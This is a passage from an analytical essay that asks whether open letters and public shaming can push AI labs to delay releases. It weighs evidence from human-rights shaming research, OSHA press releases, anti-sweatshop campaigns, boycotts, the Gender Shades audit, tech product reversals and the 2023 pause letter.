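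AI labs may also face Obasanjo's problem. A lab may sincerely want a model that nobody can misuse but not know how to build one, whereas any lab can write a report. Researchers can detect either kind of substitution by measuring the practice that critics condemned as well as the one the lab improved. For a release, that means asking how many weeks testing lasted, who had access in the meantime and what the lab did with the results. Judging Northlight by the number of pages it published would be like judging Abacha by his elections.

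### Which conditions carry over to a lab

**Allies on the inside.** A lab's closest equivalent to local rights groups is its own staff. They know what is happening, and the lab needs their skills, which gives them leverage that few dissidents have over a government. They can also leave for a competitor far more easily than dissidents can emigrate. This condition should apply fairly well to labs, although employees depend on the lab for their pay and may own shares in it, while local rights groups seldom have a financial stake in the government.

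**Shaming is more likely to work when the target depends on the critic.** This condition has the best support in the research on states, and it probably carries over best to labs too. Murdie and Davis found that pressure from other governments and international bodies had more effect than pressure from local groups. A lab depends on large customers, investors, suppliers of computing power and the governments that regulate it. Few of the researchers who sign open letters belong to any of these groups, so the boomerang pattern suggests judging a letter partly by whom it recruits. If a major customer reads the letter and asks for proof of testing before renewing a contract, the lab has a reason to respond that it did not have when only academics were asking.

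Hafner-Burton found no support for advocates' expectation that shaming works better when a government has formally accepted the rule it is breaking. Political rights improved after shaming in countries that had not ratified the relevant treaty, but not in those that had. Shamed countries that had ratified the Convention Against Torture were more likely than others to increase killings afterwards. Perhaps some governments sign treaties because they expect criticism, in which case signing is itself one of the easy concessions.

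No treaty sets how long labs must test a model, and people who agree that safety matters still disagree about what it requires. The closest substitute for a treaty is a lab's own safety framework. A critic who can quote a broken promise has a much stronger argument than one who says six weeks of testing feels short. But the treaty results give reason to doubt that a written commitment makes a lab more responsive, particularly when the lab wrote it and can change it.

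Labs are easier targets than governments in one respect, because delaying a release is within their control. A president may be unable to control every police officer and militia, but a chief executive can postpone a launch with one decision. "We can't" is therefore a weak answer to a request for a delay, though it may be an honest answer to a request for a model with no dangerous failures. It is also easier to see whether a lab has complied when the request is for something it controls.

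The differences between regimes are harder to apply to labs. A lab resembles an autocracy in how little outsiders can see, so by Hendrix and Wong's reasoning a letter that reveals something new should hurt it more than one that repeats familiar worries. But an autocrat may fear that the news will set off protests, whereas a lab's users can't vote out its chief executive, and most of them will keep using a good product. Unlike the citizens of a dictatorship, though, they can easily switch to another company. The argument about new information therefore applies to labs only if the people who learn it can leave, resign, sue or legislate.

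The largest difference between labs and governments is competition. A lab that delays a release may lose customers to one that doesn't, but a government that stops torturing prisoners does not usually lose citizens to a neighbour that continues. A dictator can have much more at stake, however. Abacha used repression to stay in power and might have lost everything if he had stopped, while executives who postpone a launch by a month keep their jobs. Competition therefore doesn't necessarily make labs harder to influence than governments. A short delay may be a smaller sacrifice than most of what human rights campaigners ask for, though a long halt in training might not be.

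The selection problem may even be reversed for labs because, as Baron and Diermeier argued, activists have reason to target companies they expect to respond. If the most cautious labs also receive the most letters, they will delay releases more often than their rivals even if the letters have no effect, and a simple comparison will overstate the letters' influence. There are too few frontier labs to correct for this with the methods Hafner-Burton applied to 145 countries.

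## What research on shaming companies has measured

Companies resemble AI labs more closely than governments do, because they have customers, rivals, and staff who can leave. Researchers have measured what happened after public criticism of factories, clothing brands, consumer businesses and a few AI products. The better studies compare firms that critics named with similar firms they didn't name. None of these studies measured when a company launched a product, so applying them to model releases requires some further argument.

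### Press releases about dangerous workplaces

In 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces workplace safety law in much of the United States, adopted a national policy of publicising its worst inspection results. The agency's head called this "regulation by shaming". Its staff sent local newspapers and trade publications press releases that named the employer and described the violations.

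*Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2020) avoids the selection problem by comparing what happened after OSHA fines just above and just below the cutoff for a press release. OSHA's offices normally issued a release if the fine reached $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions, and did not disclose this cutoff. A factory fined $39,000 is probably about as dangerous as one fined $41,000, but only the second was likely to end up in the newspaper. The comparison, which economists call a regression discontinuity design, is therefore close to an experiment.

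Johnson looked mainly at neighbouring workplaces, those in the same sector within 5 kilometres. In an earlier version of the paper, Johnson (2017), later inspections of these neighbours found about 0.45 fewer violations each when a fine was just above the cutoff. But OSHA's offices followed the rule loosely, so crossing the cutoff raised the chance of a press release by only 26 percentage points. Dividing 0.45 by 0.26 gives the effect of an actual press release, about 1.7 fewer violations per inspection. This was a 73% reduction from the average of 2.36 violations among neighbours of firms just below the cutoff.

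The improvement lasted for at least three years and went beyond paperwork. Inspections prompted by a death or by several workers going to hospital were also less common near firms fined just above the cutoff. The drop was equal to 47% of the average near firms fined just below it.

Johnson's best-known figure is that one press release improved compliance as much as 210 extra inspections. The paper's 2017 version put the number at 40 or more, counting only workplaces within 5 kilometres. Johnson explained in Safety+Health's *Regulation by Shaming* (2020) that the published figure reflects about 311 later inspections within 31 miles (50 kilometres), which found 30% fewer violations. The 210 therefore describes a modest improvement at many workplaces.

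Johnson thinks employers improved safety more because they feared their own workers than because the news reminded them of OSHA's fines. If the fines had been the main reason, employers would probably have concentrated on the violations described in the press release, but other violations fell at least as much. A press release led to 3.9 fewer violations per inspection at neighbouring workplaces in counties where unions were relatively common, and to no improvement where unions were scarcer.

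Pressure from customers may have mattered too. Duke University's Sanford School of Public Policy describes a flavouring manufacturer that lost Starbucks as a customer a week after OSHA named it. This single anecdote is weaker evidence than the union result, which comes from thousands of inspections.

Staff at a frontier lab have at least as much bargaining power as a unionised factory worker, because the lab would struggle to replace them. But the factory workers were the people in danger, so they had an obvious reason to use the news. An engineer who reads that their employer is releasing a model too early faces no more risk from the release than anyone else. People who sign an open letter also lack OSHA's written legal standards and inspectors who could return.

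Johnson's evidence is much stronger for the neighbouring workplaces than for the firms OSHA named. The named firms seem to have improved too, but there were few of them, and Johnson calls that result suggestive. If AI labs behave like these workplaces, much of a letter's effect could be at labs it doesn't name. A rival that saw Northlight publicly criticised for a rushed release might test its own model for longer without anyone crediting the letter.

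### Campaigns that raised wages

Some of the violations that OSHA publicised, such as missing guardrails, are fairly cheap to fix, whereas higher wages cost an employer money every month. In the 1990s, activists accused Nike, Reebok, Adidas and other brands of buying from sweatshops (factories with very low pay and poor conditions), many of them in Indonesia.

Harrison and Scorse (2010), in *Multinationals and Anti-sweatshop Activism*, used a difference-in-differences design. They compared wage growth at foreign-owned and exporting firms in the regions or sectors that activists targeted, before and after the campaigns began, with wage growth elsewhere. In an invented example, if wages rose by 40% at targeted plants and by 15% at similar plants elsewhere, only the 25-point difference would count as the effect of the campaigns. The method removes the effect of anything that raised wages everywhere,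 such as inflation, but it assumes that wages in the two groups would have grown at the same rate without the campaigns.

They found that the campaigns led to large real wage increases. Investment and profits fell at the same time, and smaller plants became more likely to close. An earlier version, *Moving Up or Moving Out* (Harrison and Scorse, 2004), put the rise in real wages for unskilled workers at targeted plants at 50%. That figure combines the effects of the campaigns and a higher legal minimum wage, so not all of it came from the campaigns. The higher minimum wage also reduced unskilled employment, but the campaigns did not, because hiring at the surviving plants made up for the closures.

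This is the best evidence that shaming can win more than token gestures and make companies accept a lasting cost. But the activists criticised famous brands, and much of the cost fell on the factories that supplied them. A brand can keep selling shoes while it pushes its suppliers to pay more, whereas a lab that delays its own model has no supplier to absorb the lost sales.

### Share prices and concessions

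Investors can punish a company faster than its workers or customers can. To measure their reaction, researchers estimate how a company's shares usually move with the market, then check whether they did worse than expected around the day of a protest. This comparison is possible for 342 protests against listed American companies that the *New York Times* reported between 1962 and 1990. From 20 days before each protest to five days after it, the target's shares did about 1% worse than expected on average.

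Excluding protests that coincided with other company news, such as a merger or an earnings announcement, reduces that figure to 0.4%. The number of protesters made no detectable difference, but share prices fell by about a further 0.1 percentage points for each extra paragraph of coverage in the *New York Times*. Protests about workers or consumers hurt share prices more than protests about other subjects. Companies that had already received a lot of press coverage lost less, perhaps because investors already knew about their problems. Frontier labs are constantly in the news, so one more critical letter may give their investors very little new information.

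Brayden King studied 133 boycotts of 177 firms between 1990 and 2005, according to the Kellogg School of Management. Share prices fell by half a percent on average after the announcement, and by 0.7% for each day of national coverage if the boycott continued. For a company worth $100 billion, half a percent is a $500 million loss on paper, but we can't tell from price changes over a short period whether the price later recovered. A privately held lab has no daily share price, so its executives would feel investors' displeasure only when they next tried to raise money.

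A company's share price can fall without the company giving in. King (2008), in *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism*, found that boycotted companies were more likely to make concessions when the boycott received heavy media attention, and that this effect was stronger if the company's reputation had already fallen. About a quarter of the boycotts that made the national news won concessions, according to Commetric's *Consumer Boycotts* (2020).

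A success rate of one in four probably overstates what boycotts achieve, because it leaves out those that no national newspaper covered. Some of the link between media attention and success may also arise because journalists have more reason to follow a dispute when the company looks ready to yield. The Northwestern Institute for Policy Research's *Do Boycotts Work* reports King's finding that media attention makes more difference than the number of signatures on a petition. This is still useful to anyone organising an open letter to an AI lab, because it suggests that the ten-thousandth signature probably helps much less than a signatory whose name gets the letter onto the front page.

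### Firms that answer with good news

A company can also try to stop criticism by drawing attention to its good works. In *Keeping up Appearances*, McDonnell and King (2013) studied 221 companies that became boycott targets between 1990 and 2005. They counted the press releases each company issued about good works, such as charity, environmental projects or disaster relief, in the six months before and after it was targeted. They matched each company with another of similar size and reputation that had issued a similar number of these press releases.

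The boycotted companies issued an average of 2.42 such press releases before the boycott and 3.37 after it. The averages in the paper imply that the matched companies went from 2.61 to about 2.4 over the same periods, so a boycott led to roughly one extra press release per company. None of the press releases issued after a boycott mentioned it, and they weren't longer than the earlier ones or more likely to announce a donation.

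Companies issued more of these press releases when they had more to lose. Each additional newspaper article about the boycott raised the rate by 12%. Companies with high reputations generally responded more than others, unless they had already been advertising their good works heavily. McDonnell and King think those companies felt their reputations were already protected.

The study measured what companies announced, so it cannot show whether those that issued more good news were less likely to concede, since a company could do both. Its findings are still a reason to discount a blog post about safety that an AI lab publishes soon after a critical letter if the post doesn't address what the letter asked for. A lab that already publishes a lot about safety may not put out even a post like this.

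McDonnell and King also found it hard to match companies within the same industry, because most boycotts target the industry's largest or most reputable company. Companies that had already faced a boycott were more likely to face another. The protests between 1962 and 1990 also usually targeted large firms with a history of protests against them. Activists seem to choose companies for their prominence as well as their conduct, which complicates comparisons between AI labs. If the most famous lab receives most of the letters and tests its models longest, its size might explain both.

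### The audit of face-analysis products

One study comes close to a controlled test of shaming AI companies. *Gender Shades*, a 2018 audit by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested how accurately products from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii, the Chinese company behind Face++, guessed the gender of members of parliament from photographs. Error rates were as high as 34.7% for women with darker skin, but no more than 0.8% for men with lighter skin. Buolamwini and Gebru named the companies, and the press covered the results widely.

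*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test on the same photographs in August 2018 and added two companies that the first audit had left out, Amazon and Kairos. If naming companies makes them improve, the three named in the first audit should have done better than the other two.

Within seven months of the first audit, all three companies it named had released new versions of their products. Raji and Buolamwini found that these companies' error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the audit had not named, had error rates of 31.37% and 22.50% for the same group. Those rates look similar to the named companies' rates before the audit.

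The timing fits and the change closely matches the criticism, which are two of the tests for whether a letter had an effect. The largest improvement was for the group the audit had highlighted. It is unlikely that three companies would all have made this particular repair within seven months by chance.

However, the first round did not test Amazon or Kairos, so there is no "before" figure for them. Amazon's error rate might have fallen almost 19 points from 50% in 2017 without anyone naming the company, about as much as the rates of some named companies fell, or it might have been 31% all along. Harrison and Scorse could compare changes in wages at two groups of plants, but Raji and Buolamwini had only final error rates for two of their five companies. Five companies are also too few for a statistical test to rule out ordinary differences between them.

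The audit may also have worked as much by informing the companies as by shaming them. It showed them where their products failed, and a company might fix a fault it had not known about even without press coverage. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to give some companies their results privately and publish the results of others.

Johnson found that OSHA's press releases improved workplaces the agency had not named, whereas Raji and Buolamwini found that Amazon and Kairos still had high error rates months after an audit embarrassed their competitors. This may be because employers knew OSHA could inspect them next, while Amazon had no particular reason to expect a second audit. If so, a single open letter will do less to influence the labs it doesn't name than a group that tests every new model and publishes the results.

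The repair was probably cheap, too, because a company could make it with a software update while the product stayed on sale. The critics were asking for something the companies' own sales staff would have wanted, a more accurate product. Overall error rates at the three named companies fell by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points.

Buolamwini (2019) cited both audits in testimony to Congress. But four years after the follow-up, in *Actionable Auditing Revisited* (2023), Raji and Buolamwini wrote that they still found it difficult to turn audits like theirs into real corporate accountability.

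### What these cases predict for a delayed release

The cases differ in how visible the harm was, how easily outsiders could measure compliance, how much compliance cost, and whether rivals faced the same pressure. The table compares three of them with a demand to delay a model. It leaves out boycotts and protests, which covered too many issues to fit in one row. The cost entries are rough judgments.

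| Case | Visible harm | Measurable compliance | Cost of complying | Rivals hit too? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace safety | Injuries to local workers | Inspectors count violations | Often low | Yes, any of them could be next |
| Indonesian factories | Very low pay | Wages | High and lasting | Partly, since activists targeted several brands |
| Face analysis | Errors that anyone could reproduce | Error rate on fixed photographs | Probably low | Three companies named, two not |
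| Delaying a model | Mostly predicted until something goes wrong | Release date is public, but the original plan often isn't | High and uncertain | Only if critics press every lab |

In all three earlier cases, critics could point to harm already happening. A letter asking a lab to delay a model usually concerns harm the model has not yet done, and the lab can reply that it never will. Letters should therefore have more effect soon after an accident, or when they describe a fault testers have already reproduced. They should also work better when the likely victims are the lab's own customers, since protests about consumers and workers hurt share prices most.

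A lab can fake a delay because it sets the original release date. Northlight could privately plan to release on 15 May, announce 1 May, and then "delay" to 15 May without changing its plan. In the cases where shaming worked, outsiders controlled the measurement. OSHA used its own inspectors, and Raji and Buolamwini used their own photographs. The closest equivalent would be a demand that named outside testers get access to the finished model for a fixed number of weeks before release, which would be much harder to fake than a postponement.

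The Indonesian campaigns are the main reason not to assume that labs will refuse every expensive demand. However, a lab considering a delay has to guess how far it will fall behind competitors, which is harder than estimating a factory's new wage bill. The face-analysis companies also gained a better product from the changes they made. A delay gives a lab a similar benefit only if it uses the time to fix faults that customers would notice, so critics are more likely to win a few weeks for specific repairs than several months for general caution.

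The comparison between factories and AI labs is probably weakest on competition. After OSHA shamed one factory, its neighbours could install guardrails without losing customers. If critics shame one lab into delaying a release, its rivals may test more thoroughly, as the neighbouring factories did, but, as in the two-lab race, they have no reason to release later.

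## Technology products halted or changed after public campaigns

In four campaigns against technology companies, critics wanted the company to hold back or withdraw a product, so these cases are closer to the choice an AI lab faces than boycotts or campaigns over factory wages are. Apple dropped a plan to scan its users' photos, Google shelved a search engine for China, Facebook paused a version of Instagram for children, and Amazon stopped selling face recognition to police. In each case, critics had written to the company before it changed course. All four cases are famous partly because the critics got something they wanted, so they can't be used to estimate how often letters work.

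### Apple's plan to scan photos

On 5 August 2021 Apple announced two tools for protecting children. The first would check photos against a database of known child sexual abuse images before they were uploaded to iCloud, Apple's online storage. If an account had enough matches, Apple would report it to the authorities. The second would look for sexually explicit images in children's messages and, for children under 13, notify the adult in charge of the family account.

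Two weeks later about 90 organisations, including the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2021), which published their letter, asked Apple to abandon both. They argued that once a phone could search for one kind of image, governments would press Apple to search for others, such as pictures of protests. Petitions against the plan gathered well over 50,000 signatures, according to the EFF, a digital rights group that also signed the letter. Apple first offered to let an independent auditor oversee the system (Fortune, 2021), but the complaints continued. On 3 September it postponed the tools, citing "feedback from customers, advocacy groups, researchers and others". It cancelled photo scanning in December 2022.

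Of the four cases, this one best supports the critics. Apple had announced its plan before anyone campaigned against it, so we know what it intended to do. It postponed the plan 15 days after the critics' letter. The reasons Apple later gave also closely match the critics' argument. In an August 2023 letter, Apple (2023) wrote that scanning for one type of content "opens the door for bulk surveillance", and asked how users could be sure that nobody would use such a tool to monitor political activity.

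Another reason Apple gave was that scanning would create new openings for data thieves, a concern its own engineers could have raised without any campaign. That concern may have mattered more by the time Apple cancelled the plan, 15 months after postponing it. The campaign very probably caused the postponement, although nobody can separate the letter's effect from that of the petitions, the press coverage and the security researchers who were objecting at the same time.

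Dropping photo scanning lost Apple little money, because the feature would not have earned any, but it disappointed people Apple had reason to please. In September 2021 the child protection network ECPAT (2021) praised the plan and called Apple "a late but most welcome actor", since Apple had made only 265 of the nearly 22 million reports of abuse material that companies filed in 2020.

### Google's censored search engine

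Google stopped running a censored search engine in China in 2010. In spring 2017 it secretly began building another, code-named Dragonfly. On 18 July 2018 Google's head of search, Ben Gomes, told the team he hoped to launch in six to nine months, according to The Intercept's *Leaked Transcript of Private Meeting Contradicts Google’s Official Story on China* (2018). Most Google employees did not know about the project until The Intercept exposed it in August.

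The letters began within weeks. A few months earlier, a staff revolt had led Google to promise not to renew Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage. About 1,400 employees signed an internal letter asking for more transparency and "a seat at the table" (Fortune, 2018). On 28 August, Human Rights Watch (2018) and 13 other organisations asked Google to reaffirm its 2010 promise not to censor search in China, explain its safeguards and protect whistleblowers. In late November, employees publicly demanded that Google cancel Dragonfly, and 407 had signed by name within about a day, according to Gizmodo's *Google Employees Demand Company Kill Censored Chinese Search Product*. Sixty-one organisations made the same demand on 11 December in Citizen Lab's *Response to Google on Project Dragonfly, China, and Human Rights* (2018).

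That day Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told a House committee that there were no plans to launch Dragonfly "right now". A week later, the press reported that managers had moved several groups of engineers to other work. In July 2019 a Google vice president told the Senate that the company had "terminated" Dragonfly, though a spokesperson told BuzzFeed News that this was nothing new and did not rule out a censored search app in future.

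The timing evidence that most weakens the campaigners' case is a confidential message, obtained by The Intercept (2019), that Dragonfly executive Caesar Sengupta sent to the team in December 2018. Sengupta reminded staff that managers had told them in July, before the leak, that they "did not feel we could make much progress right now". If he was right, Google had begun to lose hope before any outsider could have written a letter.

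Sengupta's account is hard to reconcile with what Gomes told staff that same month, although Gomes also thanked them for working on something "with no obvious outcome". It is even harder to reconcile with The Intercept's October report that engineers were still building the search engine on managers' instructions. Sengupta was also speaking to a team that had just lost its project, and he may have preferred to say that it had been fading anyway.

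Google also needed Beijing's permission to launch, and the trade war between the United States and China had slowed the negotiations. Reuters' *Google has 'no plans' to launch Chinese search engine* quoted Pichai as saying that by December there were no talks. So Google might well have missed its planned launch window of January to April 2019 even if nobody had complained.

The best evidence that publicity mattered comes from inside Google. Dragonfly's engineers had been studying what people in China searched for on 265.com, a Chinese web directory that Google owned. Google's privacy staff should have reviewed this work, but they learned of it from The Intercept's reporting in August. They confronted the executives in charge, and Google cut off the data. One source told The Intercept that the loss had "stopped progress" (*Google's Secret China Project "Effectively Ended" After Internal Confrontation*,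 2018). This outcome depended on a leak and an angry privacy team rather than an open letter.

Two other sources told The Intercept that the leaks and the backlash appeared to have forced executives to shelve Dragonfly. The backlash included the letters, a Senate hearing and a public call from Vice President Mike Pence to end the project. Exposure probably stopped Dragonfly, or at least made it much harder to revive, but it is unclear how much the letters contributed.

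Unlike outside critics, Google employees could check whether work on Dragonfly had really stopped. A group of them watched the code and counted about 500 changes in December and more than 400 over the next two months. They suspected the work was continuing, while other sources thought engineers were just finishing their tasks. At least six employees resigned in those months, partly over Dragonfly and how managers had handled it.

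### Instagram for children

In March 2021 news leaked that Facebook, now called Meta, was planning a version of Instagram for children under 13. Advocacy groups and politicians asked it to stop, according to EPIC's *Facebook Pauses Development of “Instagram Kids”* (2021). In May the attorneys general of 44 US states and territories wrote urging the company to abandon the plan, but Facebook continued with it.

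In September the *Wall Street Journal* reported on leaked internal research showing that Instagram could worsen body image problems for some teenage girls. Senators announced an investigation, and a Senate committee scheduled a hearing for 30 September. Facebook paused the children's version on 27 September.

Mosseri (2021), the head of Instagram, explained the pause in a blog post, *Pausing ‘Instagram Kids’ and Building Parental Supervision Tools*. He said that the project was "the right thing to do" and that critics would be wrong to read the pause as an admission. Facebook would use the time, he said, to consult parents, experts and regulators and to show them why the product was needed. He also disputed the *Journal*'s reporting. Senator Ed Markey replied that Facebook was "heeding our calls" but had to drop the project completely, according to PetaPixel's *Facebook is ‘Pausing’ Development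 of Instagram for Kids* (2021).

The pause came more than four months after the attorneys general sent their letter, so its timing reflects the leaked research and the hearing rather than the letter. Facebook made a similar move in December, when it announced new parental controls the day before Mosseri testified to Congress, according to Michigan Public (2021). By then a bipartisan group of attorneys general was investigating the company.

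But the leaked research in September was about teenagers who already used Instagram, and pausing an unreleased app for 10- to 12-year-olds did nothing for them. The pause was, however, almost exactly what the critics had asked for in the spring. Most likely, the scandal forced Facebook to concede something before the hearing, and the earlier campaign had already identified a concession. Facebook lost no immediate revenue by pausing the app, which was going to have no advertising, and it could go on building parental controls for teenagers' accounts.

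### Amazon's face recognition

The campaign against Amazon took much longer. In 2018 the ACLU revealed that Amazon was selling its face recognition service, Rekognition, to police, and led a coalition asking the company to stop. Amazon kept selling it to police for two years. During that time the face-analysis audits embarrassed the company, and critics took their case to its shareholders. The shareholders voted on several proposals about Rekognition and surveillance on 27 May 2020, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon halts police use of Rekognition*.

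Two days before that vote, a Minneapolis police officer had killed George Floyd, and protests were spreading across the country. On 8 June IBM told Congress that it would stop offering general-purpose face recognition. Democrats in Congress were proposing to limit federal police use of the technology. On 10 June Amazon announced a one-year ban on police use of Rekognition.

Amazon did not say why it acted when it did (Pisani, 2020, *Amazon Halts Police Use Of Its Facial Recognition Technology For A Year*). In a statement quoted by Input, the company said it hoped a year would give Congress time to pass suitable rules, and that organisations searching for missing children and trafficking victims could keep using the service. Some campaigners called the moratorium a "public relations stunt" (Thorbecke, 2020, *Advocacy groups call Amazon's 1-year ban on police use of facial recognition*), but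 Amazon extended it indefinitely in May 2021 (ACLU of Washington, 2021).

Amazon would almost certainly not have made this decision in June 2020 without the protests, because two years of letters had failed to produce it. Both sides of Northlight's sum changed for Amazon within about two weeks. The protests made it riskier to continue, since customers might be angry and Congress might legislate. Amazon also had less to lose by stopping, because IBM, a competitor, had just left the market.

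ACLU (2020) remarked that it "took two years for Amazon to get to this point", and the campaigning in those years should not be discounted. The marchers were protesting against police violence, and few of them were probably thinking of Amazon's software. Amazon could respond to the protests by withdrawing Rekognition because campaigners had already told the public that police were using it. As with Instagram, the letters help to explain which concession the company made, while outside events explain its timing.

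### Campaigns that failed

As late as May 2020, the campaign against Rekognition would have been counted as a failure. Whether a campaign seems to have worked depends on when it is judged, and people who choose cases after a victory will naturally overlook campaigns that have not yet been helped by a crisis.

Apple's photo scanning led to a second campaign, which has failed so far. On 30 August 2023 Sarah Gardner, leader of a new group called the Heat Initiative, wrote to Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook. She asked the company to detect, report and remove child sexual abuse images from iCloud, as it had originally planned, and to give users a way to report them. She warned that her group would make these demands public in a week. Apple refused the next day, in the same letter that set out its fears about surveillance.

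Apple's position had not changed by February 2026, when the West Virginia Attorney General sued to make it install effective detection of child sexual abuse material. Apple made 267 reports of such material in 2023, while Meta made more than 30.6 million. An earlier class action against Apple had failed, according to AppleInsider.

Gardner's campaign had a lot in its favour. It named one company and one product, made a precise demand, and concerned terrible harm that was already happening. Apple had designed a system that would have met much of the demand. But she was asking Apple to start doing something, and about 90 organisations had told the company in 2021 what would happen if it did. Apple's refusal may have been a concession to those organisations.

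The 2021 coalition also got only part of what it wanted. It had asked Apple to drop the message-checking tool as well, but Apple released a version of it in December 2021. By 2023 the tool was on by default for all children's accounts and covered video as well as photos. Apple may have softened it in response to the critics. The coalition had warned that notifying parents could endanger some children, particularly gay and transgender children in hostile families, and in 2023 Apple described the tool as offering help to the child and didn't mention notifying parents. Because both demands came in the same letter from the same signatories, the number of signatures can't explain why Apple met one with a cancellation and the other with, at best, a redesign.

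Google stopped work on Dragonfly but did not rule out trying again. It never made the promise that human rights groups had asked for in August 2018.

### What the successes share

Each of the four successful campaigns named a product and a single company, and demanded that the company stop something. A narrow target helps because it is clear what compliance would look like, and the company can't reply that the whole industry has to act first. But the Heat Initiative also had a narrow target, so having one is not enough by itself.

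It seems easier to persuade a company to stop doing something than to start. A few executives can stop a product with one decision, whereas building a new system takes engineers and money and exposes the company to blame for whatever the system gets wrong.

It also matters whether the product is already earning money. Apple gave way 15 days after the coalition's letter, over a feature that nobody was using yet. Amazon took two years to act on a service that had by then been on sale for nearly four. Each figure comes from a single case, and the companies differ in other ways, but an unreleased product is easier to drop because no customers complain about losing it and no manager has to explain a fall in sales. Dragonfly was potentially worth far more than the others, since Pichai wanted to reach more than 800 million Chinese internet users, but that revenue was speculative because Beijing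 could still refuse permission.

These companies risked only limited losses to rivals by stopping. Baidu already dominated search in China, and YouTube and TikTok already had versions for young children, so Google and Facebook gave up only a chance to catch up. Apple was unlikely to lose customers for not scanning their photos.

A new frontier model meets only some of these conditions, since the lab would lose sales during a delay and rivals may pull ahead. Critics may therefore have a better chance of stopping one feature, or sales to one kind of customer, than of delaying the whole model. A lab could leave out a feature that imitates real people's voices, or refuse to sell to police, and still release the model on time.

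## The 2023 pause letter and later letters by outsiders

Apple, Google, Facebook and Amazon each faced demands about a single product. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, made a much more ambitious demand in an open letter, asking every AI lab to pause immediately. No lab announced a pause, so most people remember the letter as a failure. But OpenAI, its most obvious target, apparently had no plans to do the work that the letter asked labs to pause.

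### What the letter asked for

OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable model, in mid-March 2023 and drew mockery for refusing to be open about how it had built the model, as Mollman reported in *OpenAI is getting trolled for its name after refusing to be open* (2023). The institute's letter is dated 22 March. It became public on 29 March, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*.

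The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI labs to immediately stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. The pause had to be "public and verifiable" and include "all key actors". If the labs could not arrange this quickly, the letter said, governments should "step in and institute a moratorium". During the pause, labs and outside experts would write shared safety rules strict enough that any system following them would be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

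The letter also asked policymakers for measures including new regulators, tracking of large computing clusters, liability for harm and public money for safety research. It did not ask labs to withdraw existing products or give up other research. It quoted OpenAI's statement that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, to which the institute replied, "We agree. That point is now."

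Outsiders would have struggled to check whether a lab had met the letter's demand. In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute suggested measuring a system's power by the total computation used to train it. OpenAI had not published that figure for GPT-4, so its rivals could not know exactly which systems the pause covered. It was also unclear when the pause should end. The institute acknowledged that the government measures it wanted would take longer than six months, but it did not explain what labs should do if the six months ended first.

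Within days, the signatories included more than 1,800 chief executives and 1,500 professors. The best known included Bengio and Stuart Russell, two leading AI researchers whom the institute had consulted on the text; Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak; and Elon Musk, who founded his own AI company, xAI, that year. Some early signatures were fake because people shared the letter before the institute was ready and somebody maliciously added names. The institute's counter stood at 31,810 signatures in August 2026. Few signatures came from the leading labs, as Roose noted in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (2023).

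### Why experts signed

For *Why They're Worried*, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Struckman and Kupiec (2023), asked some of the earliest signatories what they had wanted. They emailed 143 signatories, received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people, mostly in late April and early May.

Almost none of these signatories had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, doubted that anybody who signed "would actually expect a six-month pause". The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line", and another signatory had not read the whole letter. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, also a computer scientist, thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong, but expected the letter to have an impact because of its main signatories.

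The signatories wanted to get the attention of developers, regulators and the public. "A thousand signatures won't make a difference. Regulators will," said the robot ethicist Alan Winfield. Peter Reiner, a professor of psychiatry, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious. He believed it had slowed them down, though he admitted that nobody could know. Most of the signatories did not share the fear of catastrophe expressed in the letter and worried more about problems such as misinformation, fraud and emotional dependence on chatbots.

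The sample is small, and people who answer such emails may differ from people who don't. The interviews also took place after it was clear that no lab had agreed to stop, when admitting to having expected otherwise would have been embarrassing. Still, hindsight can't easily explain why Vardi disagreed with the text.

Even people who feared that AI might destroy the world had doubts about the demand. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* describes a debate about pausing AI, held some months later among people who mostly thought the technology dangerous. Many participants had signed the letter, but the organisers could not find anyone to argue for simply asking companies to stop for six months. One objection was that chips would keep improving during the pause, so labs would make one large jump afterwards instead of several small ones, which are easier to test. Another was that the most careful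 companies were the most likely to obey, and would lose ground to the rest. The institute answered the second objection by saying that six months was too short for anyone to catch up, but a pause that short may also have achieved little.

### What the labs did in the next six months

OpenAI said it was not training GPT-5, the model it was widely expected to be working on. On 13 April, about two weeks after the letter became public, its chief executive, Sam Altman, told an audience at MIT that an earlier version of the letter had wrongly claimed OpenAI was training GPT-5. "We are not, and won't for some time," he said, calling that part of the letter "sort of silly", according to Gizmodo. On 16 May he told a Senate subcommittee under oath that OpenAI had no plans to start in the next six months, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*. Those six months ran to mid-November, well past the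 end of the pause the letter had asked for. The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* reports that he was still describing the model as far off in June.

If Altman's account is accurate, OpenAI did much of what the letter's signers wanted from it, even though he rejected the letter. He told the senators that the letter's frame was wrong, and that labs needed audits and safety standards and "not a calendar clock pause". If OpenAI stopped for six months, he asked, "do we pause for another six?" Baron and Diermeier's theory predicts that a firm with this worry will refuse even a small concession. OpenAI would have lost little training in a formal pause, but by agreeing to one it would have conceded that outsiders could set its schedule.

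Altman's promise was also narrower than the letter's demand. OpenAI decides which of its models to call GPT-5, so it could have trained a model slightly stronger than GPT-4 under another name. At MIT, he said the company was "doing other things on top of GPT-4" that raised safety issues the letter had left out.

Nothing Altman said suggests that the letter persuaded OpenAI to put off a training run it had meant to start that summer, though it might have. He had other reasons to wait. According to BigDATAwire's *Sam Altman Debunks GPT-5 Rumors, Shifts Focus to Improving Existing Models* (2023), he thought the era of "giant, giant models" was ending and that OpenAI would improve its models in other ways. He also told the senators that the company was so short of chips that it would be better if people used its products less.

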